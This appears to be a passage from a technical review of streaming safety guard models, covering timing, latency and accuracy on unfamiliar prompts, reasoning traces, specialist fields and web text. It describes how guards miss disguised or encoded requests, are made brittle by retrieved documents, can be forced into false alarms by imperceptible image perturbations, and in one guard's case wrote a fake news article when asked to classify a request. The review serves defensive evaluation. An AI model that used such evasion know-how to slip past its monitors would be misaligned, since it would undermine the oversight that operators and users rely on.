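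In theory, choosing between these targets is the same as choosing a threshold. Suppose a share v of a prefix's continuations are harmful. The chance that at least one of 16 continuations is harmful is 1 − (1 − v)^16, which passes 0.5 when v is about 4%. The chance that all 16 are harmful is v^16, which passes 0.5 when v is about 96%. With a threshold of 0.5, a guard that learned its targets perfectly would therefore fire when v reaches about 4% if trained on the maximum, 50% if trained on the average and about 96% if trained on the minimum. An operator could probably get much the same range by moving the threshold of the guard trained on the average, without training another guard.

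Timing also depends on which models write the continuations. A guard trained only on continuations from an 8B Llama model was on time for 93.8% of responses, with 5.2% false positives. A guard trained only on continuations from a 7B Qwen model was on time for 85.9%, with 4.4% false positives. This may be because the Qwen model returns to harmless text more often, so the estimated risk rises later in the response.

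### Firing before the harm

On-time rates don't distinguish a guard that fires at the harmful words from one that fires well before them. To measure this difference, Fang and colleagues had people mark the harmful tokens in 300 responses where the harmful part was easy to locate, then compared the first marked token with the point at which each guard fired. Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B and the Streaming Content Monitor tended to fire before the marked position, while the researchers' own NExT-Guard fired close to it.

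This is consistent with Qwen's figure of 86%. A flag on the neutral opening words of a harmful sentence falls inside the marked sentence, so the Qwen team counts it as a hit, while Fang and colleagues count it as premature. Their evidence is limited because they compared overall distributions of positions, which can match even if the guard is early on some responses and late on others. They were also testing competitors of their own method.

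The two sets of results for Qwen's test also hint at early firing. Qwen3Guard-Stream in strict mode is on time for 88% to 91% of responses, depending on its size, while its first flag falls inside the marked sentence for about 86%. The difference of two to five points should be flags before the marked sentence, which are possible only in the 9% of examples where that sentence isn't the first. If the two tests are comparable, the guard fired too early in somewhere between a quarter and a half of those examples.

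As with forecasting guards, early firing is a problem when many safe responses share the same opening.

The same doubt applies to PGuard's timing results. Its developers replayed the token scores of the versions with memory and recorded the position of the first token above the threshold as a fraction of the response's length. PGuard flagged 86.3% of the detected responses within the first 10% of their tokens and 92.3% within the first 20%. The first 10% of a 400-token answer is 40 tokens, and the burglary answer would not yet contain any harm at that point.

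These percentages also leave out the unsafe responses that PGuard missed. If it caught 85% of unsafe responses, it would have flagged about 73% of all unsafe responses in the first tenth. Nobody marked where the harm begins in this test, so the results show that PGuard fires early but not whether it fires at the right place.

PGuard's developers measured how long the score stayed above 0.5 in the S-Eval responses that PGuard flagged. With moving averages, about 93% of these responses had a run of at least 50 tokens above that level, compared with only 60% to 69% for the stateless version. A trigger rule for the version with moving averages could therefore require a longer run of high scores and lose few detections. But the extra wait would delay the stop, and a steady score can still be wrong.

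### How long a decision takes

A guard also needs time to compute each score, and the generator keeps writing in the meantime. Kavumba and colleagues timed StreamGuard on H100 GPUs, starting from a text of 1,024 tokens and averaging over the next 1,024. They divided the guard's time per decision, r, by the generator's time per token, g:

ρ = r / g

If ρ is below 1, the guard finishes before the next token is ready. The generators were Llama 3 8B, which took 9.8 milliseconds per token, and Llama 3 70B, which took 99.2.

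| StreamGuard base model | Time per decision | ρ with the 8B generator | ρ with the 70B generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 0.3B | 2.4 ms | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3, 1B | 3.2 ms | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 4.9 ms | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3, 3B | 6.0 ms | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 9.5 ms | 0.97 | 0.10 |

Every guard kept up with both generators on average. For slower guards, Kavumba and colleagues estimate that the extra tokens shown before the stop equal ρ rounded up, minus 1, so a guard with ρ = 1.5 would let one extra token through.

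That estimate treats each decision separately, but delays can add up. Suppose the generator takes 10 milliseconds per token and the guard takes 15. When the generator has written 400 tokens, a guard that handles them one at a time is 133 behind. To stay within one or two tokens of the generator, the guard has to process the waiting tokens together, as Qwen3Guard-Stream's code allows.

A native guard such as PGuard has no separate queue, but scoring only every ten tokens may leave a harmful token unscored for up to nine more steps, or 0.18 seconds at 50 tokens a second.

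### What the timings leave out

The 8B pairing has only 0.3 milliseconds to spare per token on average, so one slow step can put the guard behind. Kavumba and colleagues used a simple software setup and expect specialised serving programs to speed up both models, which could move the ratio either way. The 70B generator takes 99.2 milliseconds per token, or about ten tokens a second, so speeding it up would leave the guard much less time to check each token.

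A guard adds more delay on a busy service, where it has to handle many conversations at once. The 0.8B guard from Astroware AI takes about 24 milliseconds for a step that covers 64 responses, several times as long as StreamGuard's similarly sized models take for a step that covers one.

Network time is missing too. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), which argues for guards that read hidden states, gives the total time for a system that filters the complete prompt and the complete response:

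L = T_pf + T_llm + T_rf + 2T_net

The terms are the times for the prompt filter, the generator, the response filter and the network, with the network time counted once for each filter. The paper cites measurements of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for different guard models. At 50 tokens a second, the generator could write 71 tokens in 1,430 milliseconds.

A streaming guard runs alongside the generator, so most of its work overlaps with generation, but each verdict still has to cross the network. If the guard takes 3 milliseconds and the round trip takes 30, the verdict on a token arrives 33 milliseconds after the generator produced it. At 50 tokens a second, one more token has appeared by then. Network latency doesn't reduce the number of verdicts per second, so this delay stays the same throughout the response.

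A small buffer can cover a delay of this size. For the burglary answer, the buffer has to hold three tokens, two for the two-token rule and one for the network delay, so the user waits 0.06 seconds. If the guard instead fires at the end of a 20-token harmful sentence, which still counts as on time, the buffer has to hold 21 tokens and the user waits 0.42 seconds. A longer buffer doesn't help with the 5% to 8% of responses that the 8B guards never flag.

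## Where these guards fail outside their test sets

Most of the results so far come from public datasets or from text that a guard's developers collected. Other researchers have tested Qwen3Guard on newly written prompts, models' written reasoning and ordinary web pages, and it often did much worse. Much less is known about how token-level guards fail, because these researchers mostly ran guards on complete text.

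### Unfamiliar prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guards on 1,445 English prompts, 1,300 from published collections and 145 new. Many of the new prompts put a harmful request in a professional setting, such as thesis research or a company's security test.

The table shows accuracy for the nine guards with published results on both groups. The last two columns give the estimated share of harmful prompts each guard caught, calculated from Young's totals.

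| Guard | Accuracy, published | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, published | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8B) | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 66.2% | 27.6% | 48–49% | 22–30% |
| Nemotron Safety (8B) | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
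| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 (5B) | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Some of the falls in accuracy occur because a smaller share of the new prompts are harmless. By Young's totals, 500 of the published prompts are harmless but only 10 of the new ones are, so a guard that passed everything would score 38% on the published prompts and 7% on the new ones. Llama Guard 3 (8B) caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both groups, so its 26-point fall is not evidence that it handles new attacks worse. Qwen3Guard, however, caught about nine in ten of the published harmful prompts and only about one in three of the new ones.

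Young suspects that some guards were trained on the public prompts but concedes that the test can't prove it. The new prompts are also less explicit. Some are arguably harmless, such as a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed, though Young seems to count it as a prompt that should be refused. With only 145 new prompts, each score has a margin of error of about eight points, which is far too small to explain a 57-point fall.

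The way the test handled Qwen3Guard's middle label, Controversial, could also have lowered its score. Young describes software that looks for "Safe" or "Unsafe" in the guard's output, but doesn't say what the software did with "Controversial". If it counted that label as safe or unreadable, Qwen3Guard lost points on the borderline prompts the label is meant for. Rerunning the test in strict and loose mode would show whether this happened.

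Granite Guardian 3.2's accuracy fell the least, but it was right only about half the time on either group. In 11.1% of cases, it answered the request instead of classifying it, and once it wrote a complete fake news article. Nemotron Safety also answered instead of classifying in 13.6% of cases. A token-level head can't fail this way, because it outputs only probabilities.

Guards also tend to miss the harmful requests that the generator answers. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) compares guards' verdicts with the behaviour of two generators, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-32B. With Qwen3-32B, every guard caught a larger share of the requests that the generator refused than of those it answered. For Llama Guard 3, the share was up to 3.4 times as large. On one set of 470 requests, the best guard let through 195, and the generator gave harmful answers to 186 of those.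 Adding a prompt guard to a generator that already refuses harmful requests therefore helps less than the guard's recall suggests. A response guard, streaming or not, can still catch these cases because it can judge the answer itself.

Extra text in the input can also change a guard's verdict. Many products retrieve documents and add them to the user's question before the generator answers. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) reports that adding harmless Wikipedia articles made guards more likely to answer "safe". This reduced false alarms on harmless questions but also caused guards to miss unsafe ones. Operators who add documents should test the guard with those documents included in its input.

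### Finance, medicine and law

A guard can miss harm because it doesn't know the subject. Choi and colleagues give the example of a request for ways to hide large "haircuts", which in finance are reductions in the value a lender assigns to an asset, to allow for risk. An answer could help someone misrepresent what assets are worth. To test for such gaps, they had GPT-4o write harmful prompts around technical terms from Wikipedia. Their test set, ExpGuardTest, has 2,275 items. The table gives F1 scores.

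| Guard | Prompts | Responses | Medical responses only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard (7B) | 93.3 | 92.7 | 86.2 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 84.4 | 77.4 | 62.8 |
| Aegis, defensive (7B) | 82.9 | 87.2 | 78.0 |
| Aegis, permissive (7B) | 70.5 | 73.9 | 57.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 71.1 | 84.2 | 81.9 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 17.3 | 9.3 | 20.7 |
| Microsoft's service | 14.1 | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

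The lowest scores partly reflect different policies. Bad investment advice, for example, falls outside the four kinds of harm that Microsoft's filter grades.

Specialist training explains nearly all of ExpGuard's lead over WildGuard on prompts but hardly any of its 15-point lead on responses. When Choi and colleagues removed the specialist examples from ExpGuard's training data, its F1 fell by 8.0 points on prompts but only 0.7 on responses. One possible reason for the lead on responses is that ExpGuard learned the style of the few models that wrote both the training and test responses.

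The finance labels are more reliable than the medical and legal ones, which no specialist checked. Several of the researchers have worked in banking and checked the finance items themselves. Their judgments agreed closely with those of the three language models that had labelled the set, with a kappa of 0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for responses.

Some of the "harmful" labels are debatable. One prompt with this label asks how to profit from differences in betting odds between bookmakers, which isn't always illegal, according to the label's explanation. It could reasonably be labeled Controversial, but the test has only two labels. The main comparison also leaves out Qwen3Guard and streaming guards.

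The defensive Aegis guard, trained to count Needs Caution as unsafe, scores 12 to 13 points higher than the permissive one. This is some indirect evidence that, at least on text like this, a bank or clinic using a three-level guard would probably do better in strict mode, which counts the middle level as unsafe.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their data is in English, covers three fields and may not match what real users ask. They fixed one weakness by adding 270 specialist jailbreak prompts to the training data. The new version detected more specialist jailbreaks than any other guard they tested, probably in part because the added prompts came from one of the four attack methods in the test.

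### Reasoning traces

A model's written reasoning can contain harmful instructions even when its answer is a refusal. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guards on this kind of text. It used 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese to collect 5,000 sets of prompt, reasoning and answer from four generators, two of which were altered versions that rarely refuse. Three language models labelled every part as safe or unsafe, and the majority label was kept.

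The last column of the table covers only cases where the user disguised the request with a code or cipher. All figures are F1 scores.

| Guard | Prompts | Reasoning | Answers | Reasoning, encoded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 88.3 | 84.3 | 86.1 | 38.9 |
| PolyGuard (8B) | 91.2 | 82.6 | 84.2 | 15.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 87.0 | 79.6 | 81.4 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 88.4 | 75.7 | 83.6 | 3.7 |
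| WildGuard (7B) | 86.4 | 59.6 | 69.9 | 22.7 |
| Average of all 18 | 75.8 | 66.3 | 70.5 | – |

Qwen3Guard scores about eight points lower on reasoning than on answers, although the Qwen team trained it partly on text from reasoning models. The 4B version scored 84.0 in strict mode on the team's own test of reasoning and answers, but 72.0 on the reasoning in *TRACE*. Qwen3Guard-8B did about equally well whether the reasoning came from Qwen or Gemma models.

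YuFeng-XGuard, which comes from the same company and uses the same base model as Qwen3Guard-8B, did much better. Wu and colleagues suggest that this may be because its training set is larger, with 2.8 million samples compared with 1.19 million. But the unsafe prompts in *TRACE* come from S-Eval, and YuFeng-XGuard also did unusually well on S-Eval in PGuard's tests, so some of its lead may come from a good match with that dataset.

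Every guard failed on the encoded prompts. Both sizes of ShieldGemma scored 55.5 on the reasoning, and none of the other 16 guards scored higher. The two sizes also had identical scores on the prompts and answers. They most likely flagged everything, which would give an F1 of 55.5 if 38% of the texts were unsafe.

*TRACE* has no middle label, and none of the 18 guards it tests is a streaming model. The best evidence on judging reasoning token by token is still SentGuard's test on StreamSafe, where Qwen3Guard-Stream raised far fewer false alarms than Qwen3Guard-Gen. Training on unfinished text seems to help, although in the Qwen team's own test, Qwen3Guard-Stream was often slow to flag harmful reasoning.

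*TRACE* could provide a better test of timing, because its labels come with the passages that justify them. Wu and colleagues compared these passages with guards' explanations of their verdicts, and the best explanations overlapped with them by only 15%. This measure penalizes guards that explain the problem in their own words. Testing a streaming guard wouldn't require explanations, since researchers could compare the token at which it flags the output with the start of the marked passage.

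### Over-blocking, accidental and deliberate

Guards sometimes flag harmless text because it contains suspicious words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) gives results for harmless prompts containing one, two or three words typical of attempts to override a model's instructions. The counts below assume 113 prompts in each group, which is consistent with the paper's percentages. Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged none of the prompts with one such word, one of those with two and four of those with three. IBM's Granite Guardian wrongly flagged 2 of the prompts with one such word and 12 of those with three. Qwen3Guard's average confidence in its four mistakes on the three-word prompts was 78%, so a higher threshold would probably have prevented some of them.

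Ordinary traffic is a more useful test for most operators. On the harmless user queries in *PGuard*'s collections, the PGuard models flagged 3.7% to 5.1%, and both Qwen3Guard variants flagged more. *PGuard* used only strict mode when testing Qwen3Guard on prompts. That mode counts the middle level as unsafe, so counting it as safe could reduce Qwen3Guard's false alarms.

Attackers can also cause false alarms on purpose. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) altered harmless pictures in ways that people can't see, so that guards for images and text would classify them as unsafe. Between 78% and 84% of the attacks succeeded across four guards, even though the attackers didn't know what text users would send with the pictures. An attacker could post such pictures online, and guards would then block requests from people who used them.

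The attack requires full access to the guard's weights, which anyone can get if the model is openly released. Shi and colleagues could also steer the guard towards a particular harm category, such as violence. An operator who automatically suspends accounts after a severe verdict could therefore suspend people for uploading a harmless image, such as a picture of a dog. Having a different model or a person confirm the verdict first would reduce that risk.

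These guards output only safe or unsafe with a category, so the experiment doesn't show whether a middle level would help. Loose mode would protect users only if the guard rated the altered pictures no worse than Controversial, and there is no obvious reason to expect that. Token-level moderation of the response wouldn't help, because the product blocks the request before the generator writes anything. The experiment also doesn't show whether attackers can do the same to Qwen3Guard-Stream with harmless-looking text. This would be worth testing because, under the Qwen team's rule, two flagged tokens are enough to stop an answer.

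### The same sentences, different verdicts

Guards from different developers often disagree about ordinary text. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three open guards, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, Llama Guard 3 and MD-Judge, on about 308,000 English sentences from web pages, counting Controversial as unsafe.

| Pair of guards | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|
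| Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge | 0.604 |
| Llama Guard 3 and MD-Judge | 0.340 |
| Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard | 0.301 |

Much of the disagreement arises because the guards target different kinds of content. On sentences that four older content filters had all let through, over two thirds of Llama Guard's unsafe verdicts concerned intellectual property or privacy, while three quarters of MD-Judge's concerned toxicity and the portrayal of groups. Qwen3Guard's unsafe verdicts were more spread out, with 24.0% for non-violent illegal acts, 22.8% for politically sensitive topics and 19.7% for sexual content.

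Guards look more consistent in other research. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026), three other judges agreed with Qwen3Guard-4B on 85% to 91% of 467 responses to harmful requests. These are raw percentages, which can be high by chance. Two judges who each called 90% of responses safe at random would agree 82% of the time, so if real judges called responses safe at that rate, 91% agreement would be a kappa of only 0.5. Telling help from a refusal is also easier than judging a stray sentence from a web page.

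### Political opinions and Qwen's definition

Qwen's definition of politically sensitive content covers only deliberate falsehoods. In the audit, this category accounted for between 900 and 2,500 of the 257,000 sentences that the older filters had passed, or at most 1%. But a guard that reads one sentence can't check whether a claim about a government is false or whether the writer knew it was, so it probably reacts to the topic and tone instead.

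One sentence from the audit accuses the US Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in foreigners for a voter drive. All three guards labelled it unsafe. An annotator objected that removing it would lose a political point of view, and the annotators marked 54 sentences to keep for similar reasons. The claim may well be false, so a flag could be correct under Qwen's definition. Stranisci and colleagues measured how often Qwen3Guard uses the politically sensitive category, but they can't tell how often it is right because they didn't check how many of the politically sensitive sentences were false.

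Operators of a news site or debating club could use the category label as a simple remedy, ignoring verdicts whose only category is politically sensitive topics. Switching to loose mode instead would also let through Controversial text about crime or self-harm.

### Identity and region

Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 43.6% of those mentioning cisgender people. It flagged 56.5% of sentences mentioning women and 42.1% of those mentioning men. The rates were 98.7% for Central Americans and 37.9% for Western Europeans. Llama Guard and MD-Judge showed gaps in the same direction.

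These rates come only from sentences that at least one older filter had already flagged, so they are far higher than they would be in ordinary text. One of those filters, a list of sexual words, had flagged 99.3% of the Central American sentences. Many of these may come from pornography or escort advertisements, which a guard would flag whatever nationality they mentioned. Researchers could separate bias from subject matter by changing only the identity word in each sentence and comparing the verdicts.

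Stranisci and colleagues had two linguistics students judge 500 sentences, and the students would have kept 91.3% of those that guards flagged. The students were deciding whether to remove text from a model's training data, and the researchers had deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so this figure isn't a false positive rate for a chat product. The two students agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.46, and the researchers call their work a first pass.

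The audit's examples show both good and bad uses of Controversial. Qwen3Guard gave that label to an advertisement for cannabis sweets, which are legal in some places and not in others. It also labelled a sentence about how a doctor examines a wart as Controversial, in the category Unethical Acts. The other two guards classified that sentence as safe. Loose mode would let both through. The audit's main figures don't separate Controversial from Unsafe, so they don't show how many of the identity gaps loose mode would remove.

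### Other languages

The better mode can change with the text, even within one language. On the toxic-language set described earlier, loose mode cut Qwen3Guard-8B's F1 on Arabic prompts by more than half. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) reports a multilingual comparison in which loose mode did better than strict mode in all ten named languages, scoring 91.1 against 80.8 in Arabic and 87.1 against 78.9 on average. An operator therefore can't choose a mode by language alone and has to try both on text from its own product.

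Qwen3Guard's training data is a likely source of cultural gaps. The Qwen team translated existing text into 15 more languages with its own translation model and checked the results with automatic tests and manual sampling. Like a translated test set, this data lacks whatever the original text left out. The smallest streaming model also loses about ten points on the less common languages. An operator working in one of those languages would benefit from having local speakers write some test prompts instead of translating English ones.
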